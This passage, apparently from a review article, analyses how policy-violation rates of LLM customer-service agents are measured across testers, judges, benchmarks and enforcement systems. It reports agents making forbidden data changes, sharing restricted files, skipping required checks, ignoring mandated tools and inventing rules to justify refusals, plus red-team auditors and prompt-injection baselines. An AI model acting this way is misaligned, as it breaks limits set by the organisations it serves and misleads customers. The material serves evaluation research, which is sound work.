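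The figures depend on several other conditions. The researchers placed the hostile text directly in the agent's context, so the baseline rates do not reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there. Because the tools report success, the 0% counts only calls that reached a tool, not the agent's blocked attempts. In the money-transfer scenario, the 0% also depends on the user noticing the changed amount and refusing to confirm the payment. That may be optimistic, since Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too many permissions when they get too many requests.

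A policy that blocks the second guitar would also block a customer who really wanted two. Bodea and colleagues found that the agent made the correct tool call 99% of the time without hostile text, 71.2% with it, and 81% with both hostile text and a policy. They did not test a policy without hostile text, which would have shown how many legitimate actions the policy blocks.

### One agent and several testers

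Mishra and colleagues held the agent, its policies and the starting scenarios constant and changed only who tested it. Their flight-booking service has 643 flights and eight tools, four of which can change data. The 20 policies include quoting prices only in US dollars, protecting passengers' details and limiting the number of passengers in a booking. The agent runs on a 30-billion-parameter language model that was not trained further during the experiment. Each tester had 50 conversations of at most eight turns, starting from the same 50 scenarios. The testers could see only what a customer would see, while the programs that counted violations had access to the whole trace.

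| Tester | Policies broken at least once | Violations per 100 conversations | Conversations with two or more policies broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios, with no adaptive testing | 1 of 20 (5%) | 28 | 4% |
| Untrained model, 30 billion parameters | 7 of 20 (35%) | 620 | 64% |
| Trained auditors, 4 billion parameters | 9 to 12 of 20 (45–60%) | 836 to 1,914 | 78–100% |

The agent was the same in every row, so the differences come from how it was tested. If these figures had appeared in three papers about three agents, a reader could easily have concluded that the first agent was far more compliant than the others.

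The last row covers eight auditors trained in different ways. One drew out 1,914 violations per 100 conversations and revealed 11 broken policies, while another drew out 836 violations per 100 conversations and revealed 12. As with any-of-*k* scoring, adding conversations can raise coverage but can't lower it.

A language model had judged four of the 20 policies for these results. After two people checked a sample and disagreed with many of its verdicts, Mishra and colleagues re-scored the conversations using only fixed programs. The score of the best auditors from the final training design fell from 60% to 55%, the untrained model's stayed at 35%, and the ranking did not change. The policy that accounts for the drop requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. The agent almost never changed a booking, so the program found no violations.

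The researchers also applied the new scoring to several other testers. Scripted conversations revealed one broken policy, and 11 when the scriptwriters knew in advance what would trigger each violation. A larger model playing a cooperative customer who only wanted to book a trip revealed 12.

The cooperative customer did as well as the best auditors without trying to cause violations. Mishra and colleagues explain that it completed bookings, which triggered a rule about disclosing the fare type and refund terms. The one-policy difference is too small to show that it was better, since one auditor scored 55%, 60% and 55% on three separate sets of 50 conversations. But the result does show that a friendly customer can also put pressure on an agent, by getting further into a task and exposing rules that never come up with a difficult customer. "An ordinary user" is also too vague a description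 of a test, because the random scenarios contained plausible travel requests too and revealed only one broken policy.

Coverage of 60% doesn't mean that the agent keeps the other 40% of its policies, which no tester saw it break. Most of those policies apply only when it books or changes something, and more than 90% of its tool calls were searches. In the 50 conversations with one auditor, it made 461 searches, held six itineraries, booked three flights and cancelled nothing. In another conversation, about a group of eight passengers, it never tried to book, so it had no chance to break the passenger limit.

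The experiment has other limits. The researchers deliberately left edge cases out of the agent's instructions, such as how to treat restricted destinations and claims of prior approval. Some violations may therefore result from these gaps, and an agent with fuller instructions might have a lower violation rate with every tester. The researchers evaluated only one trained version of each auditor, and the two people who checked the language model's verdicts were also authors on the paper.

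The choice of tester mattered less in τ-bench. Mishra and colleagues wrote 10 policies based on the benchmark's own rules and compared a trained auditor with the same model before training. Training raised the number of violations found in 50 conversations from 13 to 29, but the number of policies found broken rose only from two to three. They suggest that the gap in coverage is smaller because every τ-bench customer has a fixed goal, and even an untrained tester causes some violations while pursuing it. There is good evidence that the tester affects the result, but the range from 5% to 60% comes from one agent in one simulated service.

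### Rules whose facts the agent cannot see

An agent can also break a policy when nobody is trying to make it do so. In PhantomPolicy, Wu and Gong assume a cooperative user and no attacker, and the tools do not reveal which data is restricted. In one example, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. The folder contains three files with harmless names, one of which is a staffing plan that only managers and the personnel department may see. The agent shares all three files.

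The benchmark has 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones in which similar actions comply with the policy. The risky cases fall into eight categories, including sending data to somebody who has left and combining an internal report with a public document. Wu and Gong ran five models on all 120 cases, first without the organisation's rules and then with general rules in the prompt. In both conditions, they withheld the facts needed to apply the rules, such as which file is restricted.

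| Model | Risky cases violated, no rules in the prompt | Risky cases violated, rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| Total | 286 of 300 (95.3%) | 122 of 300 (40.7%) |

The rules changed both the overall violation rate and how the models compared. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 nano tied without the rules, but with them GPT-5.4 nano committed more than twice as many violations as GPT-5 mini. Testing only without the rules would have shown almost no difference among the five models.

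The rules helped a lot even though the agents still lacked the facts, probably because the agents became more cautious and used hints in the request to guess what might be restricted. This may also have led them to refuse safe requests, but for the safe cases Wu and Gong report only violations (18 of 300 without the rules and 17 with them), not refusals. An agent that refused every request would have had a perfect score on both sets of cases.

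Neither percentage estimates how often agents break rules at work, because every risky case contains a hidden restriction by design. The agents' instructions also told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong acknowledge probably raised the rates. The scoring of the second condition is less certain, because Wu and Gong state in one place that people reviewed all 600 of its traces, and in another that the analysis relies on the original logs and is only a secondary comparison.

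Whether an agent deserves blame for these violations depends on what it could have done instead. In the first condition, it knew neither the rule nor the facts, and its instructions discouraged it from asking. An employee in that position would have a good excuse. In the second, it knew that some documents were restricted but not which ones. A careful employee would check before sending an unfamiliar file to an outsider, and the lower violation rate suggests that agents can often avoid a violation without knowing the facts. But the user may not know which files are restricted either, and an agent that held back every unfamiliar file would not be very useful.

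A violation matters to the organisation even when the agent is not at fault, because the wrong person still receives the file. The 95.3% is best read as a failure rate for the whole system of agent, instructions, tools and records. It is a poor measure of how well a model follows rules, since even a model that followed every rule would have had to guess. Testing the agents with both the rules and the facts would have measured rule-following more directly, but neither condition provided both.

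Wu and Gong instead gave the facts to Sentinel, their enforcement system, which relies on the organisation's records being complete. They tested this reliance by deleting records at random. In this simulation, Sentinel caught every violation when the records were complete, but only about 52% on average when half were missing. Deleting only the outside contact with the most connections reduced the share it caught by 23 percentage points.

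## Who or what decides that a violation occurred

Sentinel, Wu and Gong's enforcement system, missed violations when its records were incomplete. Evaluators can also miss violations when their evidence is incomplete, and each kind of evaluator uses different evidence. In the airline example, the agent politely cancelled an economy ticket that did not qualify for cancellation.

Final-state scoring, which compares the final state with the gold answer, marks the run as failed. The failure does not show which rule the agent broke, or whether it broke one at all, because an agent that forgot to add a customer's bag would fail in the same way.

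An LLM judge reads the conversation and usually the tool calls. Im tried one on a run like this, and the judge passed the agent. To detect that this airline forbids the cancellation, a judge needs the policy and the ticket's fare, age and insurance status. Those ticket details may be missing from the trace if the agent never looked them up.

A rule check is a program that applies a fixed test to the trace. Im's rule check, the boundary evaluator, tests whether the gold answer includes any change to the database and whether the agent made one. Here the agent made a change that the gold answer does not include, which Im calls a "premature commitment". A more detailed check could retrieve the booking and test the four conditions.

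Human reviewers can consider all of this evidence, including whether the customer agreed to the cancellation, but they are slow and may disagree with each other.

Even evaluators that use no language model can give different verdicts, as four hypothetical runs show.

| What the agent does | Does the final state match? | Was a change expected? | Did every cancelled booking qualify? | Did the agent look first? |
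|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up an ineligible booking and cancels it | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up two bookings, only one of them eligible, and cancels both | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cancels an eligible booking without looking it up | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Looks up and cancels the wrong booking, which is also eligible | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last run is a mistake but not necessarily a policy violation. Under Im's labelling guideline, if a request was correctly confirmed but the agent applies it to the wrong item, the agent has failed the task but complied with the policy.

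Checking each step separately can also miss violations. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its check but the whole trace breaks the policy. For example, if an agent may refund a customer up to $100 in total without approval, three $80 refunds would each pass a check on individual amounts but together exceed the limit. Other violations, such as sharing a file marked as restricted only in the organisation's records, leave no sign in the trace.

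### Four evaluators on the same 2,160 runs

Im applied four evaluators to the same 2,160 runs to test whether they are interchangeable. The evaluators were final-state scoring, an LLM judge, the same judge with the policy document, and the boundary evaluator. The runs cover 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions. One condition had no safeguards, and the others had up to three "gates", which check a change before the agent makes it, return it to the agent for correction, or stop the run.

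The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each run twice, and the run passed if either verdict was a pass. The two verdicts matched in 98.2% of runs, but the judge agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 runs that failed final-state scoring and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that passed it.

The judge's high self-agreement is only weak evidence of reliability, because the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A judge that passed 95% of runs at random would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time. A judge that passed every run would always agree with itself, and it would agree with final-state scoring in 53.4% of runs, only three percentage points less than the real judge.

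To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of the runs. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. They could see the policy, the conversation and the tool calls, but not the gold answers or the evaluators' verdicts.

The table shows how often each evaluator's verdict matched the final human answer. Im weighted the 120 runs so that the figures estimate agreement across all 2,160.

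| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy compliance | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| LLM judge | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| LLM judge with the policy | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 |

On compliance, no evaluator beat the rule of calling every run compliant. The differences are too small, in a sample of 120, to prove that the evaluators are worse than the rule. The rule's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.591 to 0.776.

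Part of the problem is that each evaluator gives one overall verdict, and Im compares that verdict with the answers to three different questions. Suppose an agent transfers a customer to a human when it could have handled a permitted cancellation. Final-state scoring fails the run because the booking still exists, but a reviewer might reasonably decide that the agent broke no rule. The two results would then differ on compliance even though final-state scoring worked as its designers intended.

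### The 11 forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 runs, the reviewers confirmed that the agent had changed data it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full ones and added two stronger models.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
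|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The policy made little difference to the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the reviewers considered fully correct.

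Im's selection of the 11 runs guaranteed the boundary evaluator a perfect score. Im included a run in this group only if the agent had made an unexpected change, and the boundary evaluator flags every unexpected change. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the evaluator missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

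Im's judges gave a general pass or fail. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked judges to decide which guideline governed each of the agent's turns and whether the agent had violated it. The researchers generated 318 customer-service conversations about flights, healthcare and insurance, and altered some of the agent's guidelines so that they knew which turns broke the originals. Each judge received the original guidelines.

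GPT-5 flagged between 78% and 84% of the violating turns, depending on the subject, but judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations. Conversations average 16.6 turns, so even a low error rate per turn leads to at least one error in many of them. Yang and colleagues also selected violations that another LLM judge had missed, which makes them harder to spot than usual. The test covers only what the agent writes, not its tool calls.

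Im's gates also lacked some of the evidence they needed. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of runs without gates (19.3% for airline and 0.8% for retail), and the gates did not significantly reduce this rate. The model that checked each proposed change received only the first 800 characters of any message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. Im found evidence lost this way in two runs but did not measure how much of the gates' overall failure it explains.

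### Two reviewers with the same policy

Im and the second reviewer agreed in 84.2% of runs on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, in 75.0% on whether it was right to change the data, and in only 65.0% on whether it had complied with the policy.

They then met to discuss the criterion, as Im had planned for the case of low agreement. They decided that a run complies if its final state complies, whatever mistakes the agent made and corrected along the way. Each then labelled compliance again for all 120 runs, without consulting the other. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, fell slightly from 0.317 to 0.306. Its formula is:

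kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Under the new criterion, both reviewers answered "compliant" more often, which made them more likely to agree by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to about 63%, which may be the only reason the reviewers agreed more often. Im also reports that Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to lopsided answers, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Whether the meeting appears to have helped therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

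The new criterion also changed what the reviewers were measuring. An agent that cancels an eligible booking without checking its eligibility leaves a compliant final state, so a study with this criterion would probably not count the missing check as a violation. The comparison between the evaluators and the "always compliant" rule uses these outcome-based labels.

The reviewers met to settle their remaining disagreements, and decided 80 of the 360 answers this way, including 31 of the 120 on compliance. When Im left out these answers, the main results for the other two questions held, but the order of the evaluators on compliance changed, so Im does not rank them on compliance.

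The study is also limited to two customer-service settings from one benchmark, agents from April 2025, and judges from OpenAI. One reviewer was Im, and the other worked for the same company. The percentages may not apply to newer agents or other judges. But the study does show that a judge can be very consistent and still miss most failures, because one clear example is enough to establish that.

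### A correct result without the required check

A customer tells an airline's agent that they booked this morning and want to cancel. The agent believes them and cancels without opening the booking. If the customer is telling the truth, the final state is correct and the run gets full credit. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near-miss or latent failure, because the agent would have done the same for a customer who was lying.

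To find near-misses, the researchers use a system that turns each policy rule into a small program called a guard. For the 24-hour rule, the guard retrieves the booking and compares its date with the current time. They run the guard for each call that changes data and note which facts it looks up. They then search the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup, or another that would have given the agent the same facts. If there is none, the agent acted without the information it needed.

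Six models attempted the 50 airline tasks four times each, using the corrected tasks that Cuadron and colleagues released. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data, even though the final state was correct. Im describes these percentages as shares of state-changing calls, but they are shares of runs. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate. Its published rates correspond to 17 near-miss runs, which is 17.3% of the 98 runs in which it changed data, 16.3% of the 104 runs that ended in the correct state, and 8.5% of all 200 runs.

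Counting near-misses as violations can narrow the difference between two agents. The guards found ordinary violations in 12.0% of GPT-5-chat's runs and 18.2% of GPT-oss-120b's. If both figures are shares of all runs, as they appear to be, adding the near-misses raises them to 20.5% and 22.2%, which reduces GPT-5-chat's lead from about six points to less than two.

A rule check always gives the same result for the same trace, but that result depends on who or what wrote the code. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write the code that searches the trace. One of the researchers had read about 400 runs and found near-misses in 7%. The code by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the researcher's labels perfectly, while the code by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20% for the two agents in the sample, mostly because it missed lookups that were in the traces. The perfect match is encouraging, but it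 is based on fewer than 30 near-misses and one person's labels.

The lookup that agents most often skipped was a flight's status, which they need to confirm before moving a customer to that flight. The original benchmark had no tool for this, so the researchers added one, and the rate therefore depends partly on their version of the benchmark. The rate also excludes rules about asking for the customer's confirmation, so it does not cover every step an agent might skip.

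*PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents a system that guides an agent through a whole workflow, counts calls instead of runs. In airline runs with a correct outcome, 25.4% of the successful calls that changed data lacked a required lookup when the agent had no safeguard. The rate was 15.6% with PolicyGuide and 32.5% with the verifier by Kang and colleagues. A safeguard also affects which runs have a correct outcome, so the three rates cover different sets of runs, and the verifier's higher rate does not show that it made agents more likely to skip required lookups.

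### Breaches that do no harm or that the agent corrects

Whether a near-miss breaks the policy depends on what the rule requires. "Cancel only if the booking is less than 24 hours old" limits which bookings the agent may cancel, so an agent that correctly guesses a booking's age complies, but by luck. If the rule is "Check the booking before cancelling", an agent that skips the check breaks it regardless of the outcome. The airline warns that its cancellation tool does not check the rules, which implies that the agent must check them.

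Near-misses are worth measuring even when they break no rule. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cancellation requests and takes the customer's word without checking in 10% of them. It makes no forbidden cancellations if every customer is honest, but about five if 50 customers lie about being eligible. The agent is equally careless in both cases, but final-state scoring detects the carelessness only if the test includes customers who lie.

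Some other skipped steps are harder to object to. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found agents that were required to use a calculator tool but did the addition themselves, in one case adding $248 and $259. If the answer is right, the agent has saved time and the customer has lost nothing. Sharma, Barke and Zorn ask how designers should separate commands that an agent must obey from advice that it may ignore. The company that wrote the instructions should decide this, but an evaluator that treats every instruction as binding decides it instead.

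Under Im's criterion, a mistake does not count as a violation if the agent corrects it before the conversation ends. This seems reasonable if the agent enters the wrong meal preference and then fixes it, but much less so if it reads one passenger's address to another and then apologises. The database is unchanged, but the second passenger still knows the address. Even a cancelled booking may be impossible to restore if somebody else has taken the seat.

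When an agent takes steps in a forbidden order, Sharma and colleagues' judges distinguish between an attempt that succeeded, one that the agent corrected and one that it caught in advance. Unlike a single verdict on each run, separate counts of these outcomes would let both a bank with no tolerance for disclosure and a shop that cares only about the final order use the same study.

### From 10% to 83% on the same family of benchmarks

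Sharma and colleagues used language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then to judge 424 τ²-bench runs against them. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full credit from the benchmark, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

Many of these violations were minor. Of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, 449 were of the rule that forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. GPT-4.1 broke this rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. In one run that received full credit, the judges also objected to the agent's remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". Some violations may be counted twice, because the same instruction can appear in two of the extracted lists.

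In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to judge agent runs on the original τ-bench. The judge received the policy, the gold information and the whole transcript, and recorded what the agent did separately from what the agent said about the policy. An agent that rightly refuses a cancellation but invents a rule to justify the refusal therefore passes one test and fails the other. A run counts as a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right result but fails any of six tests. Two of the tests cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions, so not every corrupt success is a policy violation.

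*LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a system for checking tool calls, defines a violation much more narrowly. Its LLM judge flags a run only if the agent carried out a call that breaks the policy.

| Study | Evaluator | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD* | LLM judge | A completed call that breaks the policy | 9.7% of runs |
| Im | Boundary evaluator | A change to data when the gold answer has none | 11.1% of runs |
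| Rabinovich and colleagues | Guards and a search of the trace | A missing lookup despite a correct final state | 8–17% of runs that changed data |
| Cao and colleagues | LLM judge with the policy and gold information | Failing any of six tests | 27–78% of successful runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | LLM judges with extracted rules | Any procedural violation | 83% of successful runs |

All the agents in these rows worked without an added safeguard. They used different models and tasks, so the range isn't due only to the evaluators. The LEANGUARD rate alone varies from about 5% to 15% between models. But the rates can differ eightfold without one agent being eight times worse than another, because the same agent could complete a hundred conversations without a forbidden cancellation and still break the rule about messages and tool calls in most of them.

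### How an evaluator's errors change the score

Even when two studies agree on what a violation is, their evaluators can make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes affect an attack success rate, and the same formula works for a violation rate. Let *a* be the true share of runs with a violation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those runs that the evaluator flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of compliant runs that it flags by mistake. On average, the published score will be:

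Expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The first part of the sum is the violations that the evaluator finds, and the second is its false alarms.

Suppose two agents each break the policy in half of their runs, and the same judge scores both. For the first agent, the judge flags 90% of violations and 30% of compliant runs, so we expect it to flag 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% of all runs. For the second, it flags 76% of violations and 16% of compliant runs, which gives 46%. The first agent appears 14 points worse, although both are equally compliant. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both agents. The same gap would appear if two studies tested one agent with two judges that had these error rates.

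In jailbreaking research, a judge's error rate can depend on which model it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely did so for other models. A judge of compliance could easily have the same problem, because agents differ in how long their traces are and how they explain themselves.

If the error rates are the same for both agents, the difference between their scores is (true positive rate − false positive rate) times the true difference. With rates of 90% and 30%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, but the better agent still scores better.

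False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If an agent breaks the policy in 2% of runs and the judge flags 90% of violations and 10% of compliant runs, the expected measured violation rate is 11.6%. That is almost six times the true rate, and about five out of six flags are wrong.

Im's results show how large these effects can be. They measure whether the agent handled the request correctly, because the reviewers agreed more about this than about compliance. The reviewers' labels imply that the agents failed about 43% of runs.

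| Judge, with full transcripts | Bad runs passed, as a share of all runs | Good runs failed, as a share of all runs | Failure rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.5% | 1.1% | about 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 13.2% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0.0% | 42.0% | about 85% |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol would report almost exactly the right failure rate, although more than a quarter of its verdicts are wrong, because it happens to miss about as many bad runs as it wrongly flags good ones. It flagged about 70% of the bad runs and 23% of the good ones. With the same error rates, it would report a failure rate of about 28% for a better agent that failed only 10% of runs. A researcher who has measured both error rates can correct for this, but the match between the judge's average and the reviewers' average doesn't show that a correction is needed.

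## What happens when published results are compared

A company choosing an enforcement system might read that one system raised an agent's score by 12 points, another cut the share of runs with violations from 20% to zero, and a third reduced successful attacks by 44%. The company can't rank the systems by these figures, because the results use different units and come from different starting points and tasks.

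### Four enforcement results

The 12-point gain comes from PolicyGuard, the verifier by Kang and colleagues. In PolicyGuard, a second language model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes data, then allows the call or blocks it and gives the agent feedback on what is missing. PolicyGuide, a later system from the same team, turns the policy into a flowchart and gives the agent the next step each time the customer writes. Hong and colleagues, who also reviewed the 80 benchmarks, built symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary programs that check a rule, such as whether the customer owns the ticket the agent is about to cancel. *AgentPolicyForge* trains a language model to check each proposed call against a set of rules.

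| | Kang and colleagues | *PolicyGuide* | Hong and colleagues | *AgentPolicyForge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | τ²-bench airline policy | τ²-bench airline, retail and telecom policies | Airline, car assistant and medical rules that a program can check | Rules built from ten templates |
| Tasks | 50 airline | 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom | 50 corrected airline, 100 car, 300 medical | 1,070 test cases, half of them violations |
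| Test conditions | Three recent models, simulated customer | GPT 5.4, same simulated customer | GPT-4o and GPT-5, simulated user | Attacker's requests, fixed set of proposed calls |
| Evidence and evaluator | Final database and checks on the agent's statements | The same | The guardrails, set to record instead of block | Labels reviewed by people |
| Unit | Task | Task | Run with at least one violation | Attack in which a violating call goes through |
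| Aggregation | All four runs must succeed | All four runs must succeed | One run | One pass over the fixed calls |
| Reference | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt, or no policy |
| Headline result | 46% to 58% (GPT 5.4) | 46% to 62% (airline) | 20% to 0% (GPT-5, airline) | 14.8% to 8.2% |

A reader can directly rank only one of the six pairs these results form, PolicyGuard against PolicyGuide, because the same team ran both on the same tasks with GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the checker. The scores below are pass^4, the share of tasks in which all four runs succeeded.

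| Tasks | No safeguard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, agent should refuse (24) | 75.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Airline, agent should make a change (26) | 19.2% | 19.2% | 34.6% |
| Airline, all (50) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail, all (114) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, all (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide leads by only two airline tasks overall, and PolicyGuard leads by two on those where the agent should refuse. An airline that mainly wants to prevent forbidden cancellations could reasonably choose PolicyGuard. One possible reason for PolicyGuard's advantage is that PolicyGuide stops only the first unauthorised call after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and repeats the call can get it through.

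PolicyGuide's advantage in telecom, 70 tasks against 23, is large enough to leave little doubt. The *PolicyGuide* paper attributes it to the telecom policy, where 54% of the requirements depend on doing steps in order, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies. The paper's headline gain of 20 points is an average of 42 points in telecom, 16 in airline and 2 in retail, so a shop can expect a much smaller gain.

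Hong and colleagues counted a violation whenever a guardrail would have blocked a call, so turning on blocking brings the count to zero by design. The drop from 20% to zero therefore does not measure how well the guardrails work, and it is a poor basis for comparing them with PolicyGuard, even though both studies include the airline. The count also leaves out rules that a program can't check, which are nine of the 51 relevant requirements in the airline policy.

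Hong and colleagues also report how many tasks the agent completed on its first attempt, and the same figure is available for PolicyGuard. Their guardrails raised GPT-5's score from 68% to 70%, and PolicyGuard raised GPT 5.4's from 64% to 71%. These scores use the same measure, but the tasks differ because Hong and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark. This may be why GPT-5 scored higher without a safeguard than the newer GPT 5.4 did. The models also differ, so the gains do not show which safeguard is better.

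*AgentPolicyForge* can't be included in the ranking either, because it counts successful attacks under rules that the other studies do not use. The same problem would arise with Progent, which Hong and colleagues describe as limiting an agent's privileges through rules written in a specialised language. If researchers tested such a system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in the data that agents read, a low attack success rate would be good evidence that it resists those instructions, but would not show whether it makes an airline agent ask for confirmation before changing a booking.

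### The reference behind a gain

The size of a reported improvement depends on the baseline researchers choose. In the *AgentPolicyForge* test, an agent that never saw the rules carried out a violating call in 98.5% of attacks. With the rules in its prompt, the rate was 14.8%. The trained guard lowered it to 8.2%, an improvement of 90 percentage points over the agent without the rules but less than 7 over the agent with them. *AgentPolicyForge* claims a 44% reduction, which is relative to the agent with the rules.

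An agent without rules is a poor baseline for most companies, because adding the policy to the prompt is easy. Rules in the prompt also helped in Wu and Gong's study, but by less. Even the comparison between 14.8% and 8.2% leaves out the option a company would most likely want, an agent with both the rules and the guard, because the guard filtered calls from an agent that had not seen the rules.

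Changing the tools can also change the reference. Hong and colleagues tested their guardrails on MedAgentBench, where an agent works with medical records. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they had language models write one and built guardrails for 23 of its rules. They then ran GPT-5 with two sets of tools, both without guardrails. The original set has two general tools for sending web requests that the agent must write itself. The second set has eight tools, one for each kind of request.

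| Tools | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Two general tools, no guardrails | 39.0% | 64% |
| Eight specific tools, no guardrails | 23.0% | 59% |
| Eight specific tools with guardrails | 0.0% | 67% |

Compared with an unguarded agent using the general tools, the guarded agent's violation rate is 39 points lower and its task completion rate is 3 points higher, though the gain in completion could be due to chance. Compared with an unguarded agent using the specific tools, its violation rate is 23 points lower and its completion rate is 8 points higher. Hong and colleagues report both comparisons, but a researcher who wanted to stress safety could report only the first, and one who wanted to show that guardrails help agents finish their work could report only the second. The second is the better test of the guardrails because the first also includes the effect of changing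 the tools.

Developers of a new system may also use a rival system, which they run themselves, as the reference. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns policy rules into programs that check a call's arguments. ToolGuard raised pass^4 by 6 points for GPT 5.4 but lowered it by 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute the decreases to ToolGuard blocking legitimate changes.

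Kang and colleagues made a serious attempt at a fair comparison, using ToolGuard's public code and a human-prepared list of which rules apply to which tools. But they generated ToolGuard's checks only once, with GPT 5.4, and used them for all three agents. ToolGuard's developers might have adjusted the checks after seeing them block so many permitted changes. The *PolicyGuide* paper reports the same airline scores as Kang and colleagues for both ToolGuard and PolicyGuard, so it appears to reuse their runs and is not independent confirmation.

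The choice of metric can also affect whether a competing method appears to help. With GPT 5.4, ToolGuard lowered the average success rate from 64.0% to 57.5% but raised pass^4 from 46% to 52%. The agent succeeded less often overall, but there were more tasks that it passed every time. ToolGuard would therefore look harmful for this model in a paper that reported only the average, but useful in one that reported only pass^4.

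A rival guard can also score very differently outside its own benchmark. PolicyGuard-4B, which is unrelated to PolicyGuard, scored well on PolicyGuardBench. In the *AgentPolicyForge* test, it let 32.5% of attacks through, the worst result of any external guard. Both results can be accurate, because the guard judges whether a recorded trace breaks a policy in the first test and judges a call that the agent has not yet made in the second.

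### Smaller gains on stronger models

A safeguard has less to fix when the agent makes fewer mistakes. In the airline tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, both under the same policy and without guardrails. Switching to GPT-5 cut the violation rate by 32 percentage points, while guardrails could then cut it by at most 20. If Hong and colleagues had tested only GPT-4o, they would have reported a 52-point reduction from the same guardrails.

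The size of the fall from 52% to 20% is uncertain because another 10% of GPT-5's runs have an unknown result. Some guardrails need information that the original tool calls do not include, such as the customer's ID. To check these rules without affecting the agent, the researchers paused the run, asked the model to make the same call with the extra information, and then returned to the original call. If the model could not supply the information, they counted a violation. If it did not make the same call in five further attempts, they recorded the result as unknown. Under their definition, GPT-5's rate could therefore be from 20% to 30%. GPT-4o had no unknown results.

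The gain in completed tasks was also smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. The guardrails raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 36% to 48%, or six more tasks out of 50, and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, or one more task. Neither gain is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem and can try something else. This explanation is plausible, but the airline results are only weak evidence for it.

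Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with PolicyGuard. It raised pass^4 by 16 points for GPT 5.4-mini, by 12 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest starting score.

| Agent | Tasks passed in all four runs, without PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuard | Net gain as a share of the tasks it had not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
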